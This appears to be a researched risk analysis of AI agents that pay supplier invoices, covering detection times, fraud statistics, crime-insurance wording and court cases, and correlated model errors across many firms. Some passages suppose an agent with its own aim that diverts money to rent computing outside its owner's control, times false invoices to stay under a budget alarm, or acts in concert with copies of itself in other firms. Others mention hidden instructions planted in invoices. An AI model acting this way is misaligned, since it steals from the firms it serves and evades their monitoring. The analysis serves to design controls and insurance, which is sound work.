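The table changes one assumption at a time. The original case has a $250,000 cap, daily reconciliation, a median of 12 months to detect a slow diversion, and an alarm at 2% above budget. The figures for fast losses assume that staff act as soon as they reconcile the account.

| Change | Largest fast loss | Average slow loss | Chance that the slow loss passes $2 million |
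|---|---|---|---|
| None | $250,000 | $1.4 million | 24% |
| Cap of $200,000 | $200,000 | $1.4 million | 24% |
| Cap of $500,000 | $500,000 | $1.4 million | 24% |
| Weekly reconciliation | $1.25 million | $1.4 million | 24% |
| Median detection in 6 months | $250,000 | $0.7 million | 6% |
| Median detection in 24 months | $250,000 | $2.8 million | 49% |
| Alarm at 1% | $250,000 | $0.7 million | 6% |
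| Alarm at 4% | $250,000 | $2.9 million | 50% |

For a fast diversion, how often the firm reconciles matters more than any realistic change to the cap. It can't reduce the cap much below $200,000, because the agent needs $192,000 on an average day. Moving from weekly to daily reconciliation reduces the largest loss by 80%.

The cap makes no difference to a slow diversion. Halving either the detection time or the alarm threshold cuts the average loss by about half, but a lower threshold causes more false alarms because genuine spending varies from month to month. If it typically varied by 3% (one standard deviation), an alarm at 2% would go off in about three months a year even with no diversion, and an alarm at 1% in four or five. Staff who kept finding innocent explanations might stop looking carefully. An agent that could see the month's genuine spending could also avoid the alarm by adding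 false invoices only when the total would stay below the threshold.

Faster detection is therefore the best way to reduce slow losses, and some evidence suggests that firms can achieve it. In ACFE's study, frauds lasted a median of nine months at organizations that proactively monitored and analyzed their data, compared with 16 months at those that did not. The median was eight months at organizations that used surprise audits and 16 months at those that did not. Organizations that use these controls may be better run in other ways, so the controls probably don't explain the whole difference.

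Outside auditors are unlikely to speed up detection much. They uncovered only 2% of the frauds in the study, after a median of 18 months. An auditor who samples payments at random can easily miss a few false ones.

### Whether agents would be easier to catch than people

The 12-month median comes from frauds by people and may be too high or too low for agents. It is also unclear which type of human fraud is the best comparison. Frauds by employees below management level lasted a median of eight months, which would imply an average loss of about $1 million at $80,000 a month. Billing schemes, which are closer to a payables agent's work, lasted 14 months, which would imply about $1.7 million.

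Agents might escape detection for longer because they give colleagues fewer clues to report. Employee tips accounted for roughly 24% of detections in the study. If agents' diversions produced no such tips and nothing else changed, the median time to detection would rise to almost 16 months and the average loss to about $1.9 million. This assumption is pessimistic because staff could still notice the consequences of a bad payment.

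The true median for people could also be longer than 12 months, because ACFE counts only detected frauds. An agent could be even harder to catch if it produced consistent paperwork for every false invoice and never needed a colleague to cover its work.

But an agent leaves fuller records than most clerks do, and a firm can check all of them with software. Human frauds caught by automated monitoring or account reconciliation had lasted a median of seven or eight months. If the firm caught each of its agent's diversions after seven months, the average slow loss would fall to about $850,000.

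This advantage depends on the firm using the records, which GSA failed to do with its bots. There is no published data on how long diversions by agents last, so the example firm should plan for a range of detection times. Detection times of seven to 24 months give average slow losses of about $850,000 to $2.8 million.

### What counts as a tolerable loss

Managers can apply the prudent official's test by comparing the cost of a control with the losses it prevents. Suppose the example firm used software to check all 48,000 small payments throughout the year. Investigating the flagged items would take about 313 hours and cost $15,650 at $50 an hour, not counting the software. If the checks cut the median detection time from 12 months to nine, the average loss from a slow diversion would fall by about $350,000. The checks would pay for themselves if the yearly chance of such a diversion starting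 was above about 4.5%. Nobody knows the real chance, but the calculation shows why a control can be worth buying even when the expected loss is below $2 million.

Shareholders also care about what the agent saves. Having people approve every small invoice would cost the firm about $200,000 a year. If they caught every slow diversion, that would be worth paying only if the yearly chance of one was above 14%, or above 28% if they caught half. Shareholders might therefore reasonably accept an agent that occasionally lost money, especially if cheaper checks could limit the damage. They would find it harder to accept losses at many firms at once, even if each firm's loss was small.

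The certified fraud examiners in ACFE's survey estimate that organizations lose 5% of revenue to fraud each year. For the example firm, that would be $20 million, which is half its pre-tax income and more than 20 times the $960,000 slow diversion. Although the SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection* repeats the estimate, it is still the examiners' opinion. Nobody measured it from the accounts of a representative group of firms, and people who investigate fraud for a living may overestimate how common it is.

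ACFE also applies the 5% to the world's total economic output to get more than $5.5 trillion a year. This is rough because economic output differs from the combined revenue of organizations. The example firm shouldn't assume that it already loses $20 million a year and that another $1 million would make little difference.

Someone worried about what an agent could do with the money would set the limit differently. When a firm pays a supplier twice by mistake, the money goes to an ordinary business that may return it, whereas an outsider who manipulates the agent is a criminal who keeps it. An agent with an aim of its own might spend the money on computing that its owner doesn't control. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for a server with a suitable chip, $80,000 a month would keep about 36 servers running continuously. Even if the firm later recovered its loss, the agent would already have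 used the servers.

From this point of view, the threshold of 5% of pre-tax income is irrelevant. A larger company would have a higher threshold, but $80,000 would buy the agent just as much computing. The first few thousand dollars could also matter more than the rest if they paid for an account or service that let the agent keep operating outside the firm. The firm should therefore try to catch the first payment to an unconfirmed account, however small. The example firm pays about five unfamiliar accounts a day, so an employee could check them against the confirmed list every morning instead of once a week.

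## Crime insurance for losses caused by AI agents

A firm can insure against some of the losses its controls fail to prevent. The usual product is a commercial crime policy, also called fidelity insurance, which pays a firm for money it loses to theft or fraud. A liability policy instead pays when the firm must compensate someone it has harmed. If an agent sends the example firm's money to the wrong account, the loss is the firm's own, so it would claim first on its crime policy. But insurers wrote crime policies with dishonest employees and outside fraudsters in mind, and an AI agent that diverts money for its own ends may count as neither.

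### What a standard policy covers

The *Commercial Crime Policy* (2021) is a standard form, with an edition date of June 2022, from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes model policies that insurers can adopt or adapt. A crime policy consists of separate promises, called insuring agreements, and covers only losses that fit at least one agreement the firm has bought. The table shows the four agreements that matter most for payments.

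| Insuring agreement | What it covers | Words that often decide a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Employee theft | Money that an employee steals | An employee is a "natural person" whom the firm pays and can "direct and control" |
| Computer fraud | Money that leaves because of a fraudulent entry or change of data in a computer system | The transfer happens "without your knowledge or consent" |
| Funds transfer fraud | Money that the bank sends on a false instruction | An "imposter" issued the instruction |
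| Fraudulent impersonation | Money that the firm sends because someone poses as a supplier, customer or colleague | The firm acted in "good faith reliance" on the request |

Suppose the example firm's policy has a limit of $1 million and a deductible of $25,000. If a clerk stole $960,000 over a year in 192 payments of $5,000, the insurer would pay $935,000, because ISO's form combines all of one employee's thefts into a single occurrence. If each payment counted as a separate occurrence, the insurer would pay nothing, because each one is below the deductible.

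The firm would need payment records to prove its claim. The form excludes losses that a firm can prove only by calculating what its profit or inventory should have been, so an unexplained budget overrun could start an investigation but wouldn't support a claim by itself.

### Three losses at the example firm

Suppose the agent misdirects $100,000. If a clerk had stolen the same amount, the firm would collect $75,000. The next table shows how ISO's wording would probably apply to the agent.

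| Agreement | The agent pays 20 bills twice by mistake | An outsider manipulates the agent | The agent diverts money with no outsider involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee theft | No, because nobody stole the money | No, because the thief isn't an employee | No, because the agent isn't a "natural person" |
| Computer fraud | No, because nobody committed fraud | Unclear | Probably not |
| Funds transfer fraud | No | Only if the outsider instructs the bank while posing as the firm | No, because there is no imposter |
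| Fraudulent impersonation | No | Possibly, if the firm verified the request | No, because there is no imposter |

The simplest case is a duplicate payment made by mistake. The form's definition of theft doesn't mention intent, but it requires an "unlawful taking", and a duplicate payment isn't one. The firm would have to ask its suppliers for the money back and bear the loss of whatever they didn't return.

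When an outsider manipulates the agent, cover depends on the method. The firm is most likely to be covered if a fraudster poses as a supplier and asks for payments to go to a new account. Employees maintain the example firm's vendor master file, so a person would have relied on the false request, even though the agent then made the payments. If the agent could edit the file itself, either side could win a dispute over cover. The insurer might argue that software can't rely on anything in good faith, and the firm could reply that "you" in the policy means the company, which acts through whatever it uses to do its work.

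Many other frauds involve no impersonation, such as when a genuine supplier bills for chairs it never sent. A fraudster who invents a supplier isn't impersonating an existing one either, and ISO defines a vendor as someone who provides, or has provided, goods or services under a written agreement.

A hidden instruction in an invoice might qualify as computer fraud, because the invoice file is electronic data that someone fraudulently sent into the firm's system. But this agreement excludes losses from an employee "or other person or entity" acting on a fraudulent payment instruction, so the claim could depend on whether an AI agent is an "entity". If it is only software, the exclusion may not apply, and the firm would have a reasonable case. Another exclusion applies to losses from fraudulent entries by anyone with "authorized access" to the system. The agreement might therefore not cover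 the loss if a dishonest supplier uploaded the invoice through the firm's own portal, even though it might if a stranger emailed the same file.

Other insurers' wording can be narrower. Carlton Fields' *Federal Court Rejects Computer Fraud Coverage for Social Engineering Loss* describes a policy that covered the deception of "an Employee or Authorized Person" by a "natural person". A firm with that wording could have trouble claiming if the fraudster deceived only its AI agent, or used an AI agent to send the messages.

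Probably none of the agreements covers the third loss. The agent isn't an employee, and it used its own login, so there was no imposter. That leaves the computer fraud agreement. If the firm argues that the agent committed fraud, it treats the agent much like a person or entity, and the insurer can cite the exclusion for authorized access. If the firm argues that the agent is just a tool, the exclusion may not apply, but then it is hard to say who committed the fraud. ISO's definition of an occurrence includes events "not committed by any person", which helps the firm a little, but the definition governs how to count losses and doesn't remove the requirement of a fraudulent entry.

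The insurer could also rely on an exclusion for dishonest acts by "authorized representatives". In *Southern California Counseling Center v. Great American Insurance Co* (2016), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit applied similar wording to a payroll service that had direct access to its client's bank account. The judges thought the exclusion covered anyone the client had allowed to handle its funds, because the client was responsible for vetting and supervising them. A firm has the same responsibility for its AI agent. But the decision sets no precedent and concerned a business run by people, so it doesn't settle whether software can be a representative.

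The result would change if an employee had told the agent to take the money. The agent would then be the employee's tool, and the employee theft agreement should apply. The form covers theft by an employee "whether identified or not", so the firm wouldn't have to name the thief. But the firm would have to show that an employee was responsible. If the agent shared the controller's login, the records might not show whether the agent or the controller had made the payment.

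### When an authorized person sends the money

US appeals courts have sometimes disagreed on whether computer fraud insurance applies when a fraudster tricks an employee into making a payment. Two decisions from July 2018 favored the firms that lost money.

The first involved Medidata, a software company. A fraudster emailed its accounts payable department using the president's name, picture and email address and asked for $4.8 million, supposedly for an acquisition. National Law Review reports that other officers approved the transfer before it went out. The insurer refused to pay because nobody had hacked Medidata's systems. In *Medidata Solutions Inc. v. Federal Insurance Company* (2018), the Second Circuit ruled that the code disguising the sender was a fraudulent entry of data into the email system, and that the employees' own actions did not break the link between the fraud and the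 loss. Its order upheld an award of about $5.8 million, including interest, but has no precedential effect.

A week later, the Sixth Circuit decided *American Tooling Center, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America* (2018). American Tooling, a Michigan manufacturer, paid about $834,000 to someone posing as its Chinese supplier. The treasurer typed the new bank details into the bank's website, and the assistant comptroller approved each wire from his own computer.

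The insurer argued that the company had suffered no direct loss because it already owed the money to the real supplier. The court disagreed, reasoning that someone about to repay a debt with a five-dollar bill still loses five dollars if a thief snatches it. The court also rejected the insurer's claim that computer fraud meant only hacking, because the policy covered using "any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer".

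The Ninth Circuit had reached the opposite result that April in a claim by a seafood company, Aqua Star. Mealey's (2018), a legal news service, reported that the judges considered an authorized employee's action the direct cause of the loss. But in *Ernst & Haas Mgmt. Co. v. Hiscox* (2022), the same court found coverage for a $200,000 loss. It ruled that fraudulent emails had directly caused the loss, even though an employee had started the wire transfer, according to *Commercial Crime Policy Covers Loss Involving Fraudulent Email*.

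These decisions give some support to a firm's claim if an outsider deceives its agent. If an employee's decision to pay doesn't necessarily break the link between a fraud and a loss, an agent's decision to pay may not either. But none of the cases involved an AI agent, and the result depends heavily on the policy. Insurance Journal's *Impact of Court Ruling Chubb Unit’s Crime Policy Covers ‘Spoofed’ Wire Transfer* (2018) reported a lawyer's view that Medidata's facts and policy wording might limit the decision's influence.

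Policy wording has also changed since then. According to IRMI, the June 2022 editions of ISO's crime forms included extensive changes, some of which altered coverage. Under the 2022 form, the exclusion for acting on fraudulent instructions would probably keep a claim like Medidata's out of the computer fraud agreement. To be covered, the company would need to have bought the fraudulent impersonation agreement and met its conditions.

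An older case is more relevant to an agent that diverts money without an outsider's involvement. Pestmaster Services had allowed a payroll company, Priority 1, to transfer money from Pestmaster's bank account to pay Pestmaster's payroll taxes, but Priority 1 kept the money. The Ninth Circuit decided in 2016 that computer fraud required an unauthorized transfer, so the policy didn't cover transfers that Pestmaster had authorized (*Pestmaster Services, Inc. v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America*, FindLaw). The court didn't decide whether the policy covered two other transfers, totaling $11,991.89, that Pestmaster allegedly hadn't authorized.

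By the same reasoning, a firm that gave its agent spending authority may have authorized the agent's bad payments. The firm could argue that it authorized payments only to listed suppliers and only up to $5,000. This would be easier to prove if those limits were in a written policy and in the payment software. The firm would still have difficulty claiming for a false payment within the limits.

### AI exclusions and new cover in 2025 and 2026

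Insurers have begun adding AI exclusions to liability policies. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, two for general liability policies and one for policies covering products and completed work. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that, depending on the version, the exclusions remove cover for bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes ISO's definition of generative AI, which includes any trained model that can create "content or responses". A payables agent would fit that definition, but these policies don't normally cover misdirected payments, so the exclusions would make little difference to the firm's $100,000 loss.

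A more relevant exclusion, which the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025, applies to policies that cover directors and officers, professional errors, and the management of benefit plans. It removes cover for claims arising from the use of AI or from the firm's own policies and procedures on AI. If shareholders sued the example firm's directors for failing to supervise its agent, this exclusion could leave the directors uninsured.

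Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use these exclusions. In July 2026, an executive at Verisk, ISO's parent company, who helped write the ISO versions told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected insurers to quickly add some kind of AI exclusion to most types of policy, which could eventually include crime insurance. She also thought some insurers might charge extra to cover AI risks instead of excluding them.

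A liability policy may cover AI by default until the insurer adds an exclusion. The 2022 crime form doesn't mention AI, but a crime policy covers only the causes it lists, so the loss can go uninsured if an agent diverts money, even without an AI exclusion. The firm needs an insurer to add cover for this loss explicitly.

The law firm Fenwick compares AI with cyberattacks, which older policies neither mentioned nor excluded. Insurers later wrote exclusions, extra cover and separate cyber policies. Fenwick reports that insurers are now writing both exclusions and explicit cover for AI, with exclusions more common.

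A firm considering an AI policy should ask whether it covers the firm's own stolen money or only claims by other people. The firm should also ask whether the insurer requires proof that a person intended the loss, whether honest mistakes are covered, and whether cover continues after the vendor updates the model. The insurer may want a low limit, because a fault in a popular model could lead many firms to claim at once.

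ISO's standard form excludes losses involving "virtual currency of any kind", which would probably include an agent's payments in USDC, but insurers can add cover for digital currency. PropertyCasualty360's *Fidelity Amendatory Endorsements Part V* (2024) describes an endorsement, or amendment to the policy, that adds this cover to the employee theft or computer and funds transfer fraud agreements. The endorsement doesn't make the agent an employee, so the third loss could still go unpaid. The deductible would also make the cover worthless for an agent with only $500 in its vault.

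### Insurers' conditions as controls

Under ISO's fraudulent impersonation agreement, the firm must make a reasonable effort to verify a request "but not through email", and must document the result before sending any money. American Tooling had no process for verifying changed bank details, so it would not have met this condition.

The condition is a useful control because it gives the firm a financial reason to phone suppliers. Three 15-minute calls a day would cost the example firm about $9,400 a year. The calls would expose many false requests before the firm paid them, so they might well save more than the insurance paid out.

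A firm can satisfy an insurer without stopping a fraud, because the form doesn't specify which phone number to use. If an employee calls the number in the fraudster's email, the fraudster will confirm the new account. The employee has still made some effort to verify the request, though the insurer could dispute whether that effort was reasonable.

The firm might also be unable to do all the verification the policy requires. The form requires the same verification for a "transfer instruction", a term it defines so broadly that it might include an ordinary emailed invoice. At five minutes per call, phoning suppliers about all 192 of the agent's daily invoices would take 16 hours a day. The example firm should ask its insurer to confirm in writing which requests need a call and whether an AI agent can make it.

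ISO's form doesn't require dual authorization for payments. Medidata and American Tooling each lost money even though more than one person had approved the transfer.

Insurers can also ask about controls before they sell a policy. *Ninth Circuit Upholds Rescission of Crime Policies Based on Misrepresentation in Application* describes a firm that was asked, when it applied, whether it kept clients' money in separate bank accounts. The court let the insurers rescind the policies, canceling them as if they had never existed, because of a material misrepresentation. If the example firm told its insurer that two people approve every payment above $50,000 when an agent had replaced one of them, it could lose its cover for employee theft as well.

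That risk encourages accurate answers, but the insurer may not check them until the firm makes a claim. ISO's form gives the insurer the right to inspect the firm but doesn't require it to. Someone inside the firm still has to confirm that employees are making the calls.

ISO's cover for an employee ends as soon as certain senior people or the human resources department learn that the employee has stolen or acted dishonestly, which gives the firm a strong reason to stop that person from handling payments. An insurer could similarly suspend cover for an agent once the firm learned that the agent had diverted money, until someone fixed the cause. That condition alone would discourage the firm from looking for problems, so the insurer should also require regular checks of the agent's payments.

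## The same AI model in many firms

A firm designs its controls around its own losses, and its auditor judges the controls on the same basis. Nobody is responsible for the total loss across firms, yet when many firms use the same AI model, one fault could cost all of them money at once. If 1,000 firms like the example firm each lost $960,000 to a slow diversion, together they would lose $960 million, but no single loss would reach the $2 million materiality threshold.

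As a share of profits, the total is no worse than a single firm's loss. The 1,000 firms would have a combined pre-tax income of $40 billion and would lose 2.4% of it, the same share as each firm. The bigger difference is where the money might go, which depends on the cause:

- **Error.** If the model misread credit notes as bills, thousands of ordinary suppliers would each receive a little too much, and the firms could ask for it back.
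- **Outside manipulation.** A criminal who found a hidden instruction that worked on one firm's agent could send it to the other firms too. The total would be about as much as the thieves tried to take from Bangladesh's central bank.
- **An aim of the model's own.** Copies of the model in different firms might all send money to the same place without communicating. At $80,000 a month from each firm, they could rent about 36,000 servers instead of 36. This case is hypothetical.

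### One shared fault or many separate ones

Suppose each of the 1,000 firms has a 2% chance (an invented rate) of losing $960,000 this year. The table compares separate faults, which affect firms independently, with a single fault that affects all of them or none.

| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's chance of a loss | 2% | 2% |
| Average total loss per year | $19.2 million | $19.2 million |
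| Typical year | About 20 firms lose money | No firm loses money |
| Worst year in 50 | About 30 firms lose $29 million | All 1,000 firms lose $960 million |

Each firm faces the same risk in both columns. A manager comparing the cost of a control with the firm's expected loss of $19,200 a year would therefore make the same decision in both cases, even though the worst year is 33 times as costly when the fault is shared.

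Real faults would fall between these extremes. Firms that use the same model still give it different permissions, and a model that tries to pay a fake supplier will fail wherever fixed code checks the bank account. But firms also copy each other's controls. If they all bought the same payables software with the same default settings, a payment that got past one firm's checks would probably get past the others' too.

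### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

A faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike showed how quickly one supplier's mistake can spread. CrowdStrike's Falcon software protects computers from hackers and runs in the kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company released an update to help Falcon detect new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the release as part of regular operations.

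The update crashed Windows computers and affected more than 8.5 million machines, according to Help Net Security's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage*. The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown* reports that television stations went off the air, hospitals canceled appointments and air travel was disrupted. CrowdStrike traced the crash to several shortcomings, mainly a mismatch in the inputs that parts of its software used, which its validation had failed to catch (The Hacker News, 2024).

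An AI vendor that updates a model on its own servers can change thousands of customers' systems at once. If those customers' agents can spend money, the update can affect their payments before any customer has tested it.

The comparison fails because a slow diversion of money is harder to detect than a crash. Everyone with a crashed computer knew immediately. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says customers and partners restored many systems within hours, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were online again by July 29. An agent that diverts money slowly keeps working normally, so its owner has no obvious reason to call the vendor.

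The difference also affects how well a vendor can test an update on a few customers first. If an update crashes computers, a trial at ten firms will expose the problem within minutes. If each of the ten firms has the example firm's 5.6% monthly chance of detecting a slow diversion, there is only a 44% chance that at least one will notice it in the first month. A vendor that heard no complaints in a week-long trial would have learned little about this kind of fault.

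### Whether different models make different mistakes

Firms could reduce the risk of a shared fault by buying models from different vendors, as long as those models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 of them. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. They couldn't count all matching answers, because two good models will agree whenever both are right.

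On one set of 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers, pairs of models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. On another set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Random choice is a low baseline, because a question may have one wrong answer that would tempt almost anybody. Two strangers who both got a question wrong might also choose the same answer more than a third of the time. This is little help to a firm, because a good forgery is also designed to make the wrong answer tempting.

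Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did models built on the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures. Firms that all choose one of the best available models may therefore see more of the same errors, even if they use different vendors.

Two products can also be almost identical without the buyer knowing. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A firm that wants a second model to check the first should give both the same invoices with known errors and count the errors both miss.

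Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms used AI models to rank the same applicants, and each firm interviewed its top quarter. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference. In payments, the danger would be wrongful acceptance rather than wrongful rejection, because a false supplier accepted by one firm's model might be accepted by most of the others.

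### How many independent opinions a firm gets

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much a panel of different models adds. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

Kohli used a standard statistical formula to convert the panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

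effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

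A firm could use such a panel in several ways. The table applies Kohli's results to three of them.

| Rule | Items decided without a person | Wrong decisions among them |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the best single model | 1,000 | 282 (28%) |
| Follow the majority of nine | 1,000 | 280 (28%) |
| Accept only unanimous answers | 319 | 29 (9%) |

The majority vote was barely better than the best model alone. Requiring unanimity cut the error rate by about two thirds but would have sent 681 items to a person. Kohli chose many items on which people disagreed, so a panel reviewing routine invoices would probably refer far fewer cases. The firm would still benefit more from investigating any disagreement than from letting the majority decide.

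More recent studies reach similar conclusions in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of AI judge, and paying for the vendors' higher-tier models didn't remove the correlation.

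*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six labs and found that they tended to get the same questions right and wrong, with an average correlation of 0.43. The estimate comes from only 41 questions, and the study treats the size of the correlation as unstable, but it was positive under both scoring methods.

None of these experiments used invoices, but their results give a rough idea of how much a second vendor's model helps as a checker. In the earlier example of two checkers that each miss 10% of bad payments, the expected loss would be about $18,000 with a correlation of 0.39. That is less than half the loss with one checker, but more than four times what a manager would expect if they assumed the checkers were independent.

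A second vendor gives better protection against faults that begin inside one company, such as a bad model update, which won't normally change a competitor's model. The experiments measured wrong answers to questions, so they can't show how often models from different vendors would obey the same hidden instruction or share an unauthorized aim.

### Who could see a pattern across firms

A single firm sees only its own unexplained overspend. Several other organizations have information from many firms, but none has everything it needs to recognize a shared fault.

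| Organization | What it could notice | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI vendor | Similar complaints from customers on the same model version | Whether a payment was wrong, because it doesn't have the firm's orders and bank statements |
| Bank | Many of its business customers paying the same new account | Payments by other banks' customers |
| Payment network | Payments from many banks to one account | The purpose of each payment, and any scheme that uses many accounts |
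| Insurer | A cluster of similar claims | Losses that its policies don't cover |
| Financial regulator | Incident reports from several banks | Losses at ordinary companies, which it doesn't supervise |

If all the money goes to one account, the bank that holds that account is best placed to spot an outsider's scheme. An account that suddenly received $80 million a month from 1,000 unconnected companies would stand out. If the outsider used 1,000 accounts, each would receive only $80,000 a month, which could pass for a small supplier's income.

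Insurers have a strong reason to look for faults shared across firms, because many claims at once could cost them far more than they planned for. But a firm whose crime policy doesn't cover money diverted by its agent would have little reason to file a claim, so the insurer might never hear about the loss.

The AI vendor is the only organization in the table that can correct the model. To recognize the fault, it needs evidence from customers' records, including the invoice, the payment and the exact model version. It may also have a commercial reason to treat each complaint as the customer's mistake.

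### What regulators have said about a few AI suppliers

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities in many countries, though its decisions aren't legally binding. Its October 2025 report on how those authorities monitor AI includes a case study on financial institutions' reliance on a few critical suppliers (FSB, 2025).

The FSB found concentration in the markets for chips, cloud computing, training data and AI models. It noted that building a generative AI model is too expensive for most financial institutions, so they often have to use a supplier's model or go without. Newer models that companies can download and run themselves could reduce that dependence. The FSB also warned that using too many suppliers can make an institution's systems hard to manage.

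The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organization. Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data on AI every year, and none more often. Only a few gathered data on whether AI was making institutions act alike in financial markets, and the FSB said there was still little evidence that this affected market outcomes.

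The FSB suggests that authorities could count how many institutions use each popular model, which would also help with payments. Without that number, nobody can estimate how far a fault in one model might spread. The FSB also suggests tracking reports of "material" incidents at AI suppliers. Like an audit, this could miss a slow diversion because each institution might consider its own loss too small to report.

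The FSB's work in 2026 focused on what each institution should do. In June, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposed 12 voluntary practices, the last of which covers risks from outside suppliers, including concentration. An institution can use this advice to prepare for a supplier's failure, but it can't reduce market concentration on its own. In an August letter to the G20 that dealt particularly with cyber risk, FSB chair Andrew Bailey urged financial institutions to ensure that their critical suppliers were resilient (FSB, 2026).

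The final guidance, published on October 15, says more about agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB now wants firms to define clearly when an agent must ask for human approval. The FSB also dropped a draft guideline that told institutions to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the guidance also says an agent's behavior can change when it gets new tools or prompts.

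All of this guidance is for financial institutions. A manufacturer or retailer whose agent pays suppliers doesn't have to follow it, and the FSB's monitoring proposals wouldn't count that company among a model's users.

### Why a shared fault may be easier to find

Using the same model also has an advantage: one firm's discovery can protect all the others. With 1,000 firms and a 5.6% monthly chance of detection at each, about 56 firms would notice the diversion in the first month. If one in ten of them told the vendor, it would receive about six reports. If the vendor then recognized the pattern and corrected the model, the total loss would be about $80 million, compared with $960 million if the diversion continued at every firm for a year.

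Using more models could slow this process. Suppose the 1,000 firms were divided equally among ten models, and a vendor needed three reports to recognize a pattern. A fault in one model would affect only 100 firms, but the vendor would receive about one report every two months and might need five or six months to get three. By then, the 100 firms would have lost $40 million to $48 million. Splitting the market would therefore cut the number of affected firms by 90% but the cost of one fault by only about half. Ten models might also have more faults among them than one, but the variety would still prevent the worst case, in which every firm is affected and nobody notices.

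These estimates assume that each firm notices the diversion independently of the others. If all 1,000 firms used the same 2% budget alarm, an outsider or an agent that knew about it could stay below it at every firm. Fear of bad publicity may also deter firms from reporting what they find. If only one in 100 firms that found the diversion told the vendor, the chance of at least one report in the first month would be about 43%.

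Fixing a model for everyone is also risky, because any mistake in a hurried fix would reach customers the same way the original fault did. The vendor could instead suspend payments while it investigated, but 1,000 firms like the example firm would then have to handle 192,000 invoices a day some other way. The example firm should decide in advance which suppliers it would pay by hand. It should also ask for a contract that requires the vendor to warn it promptly when another customer reports a payment fault, and to say which model versions are affected.
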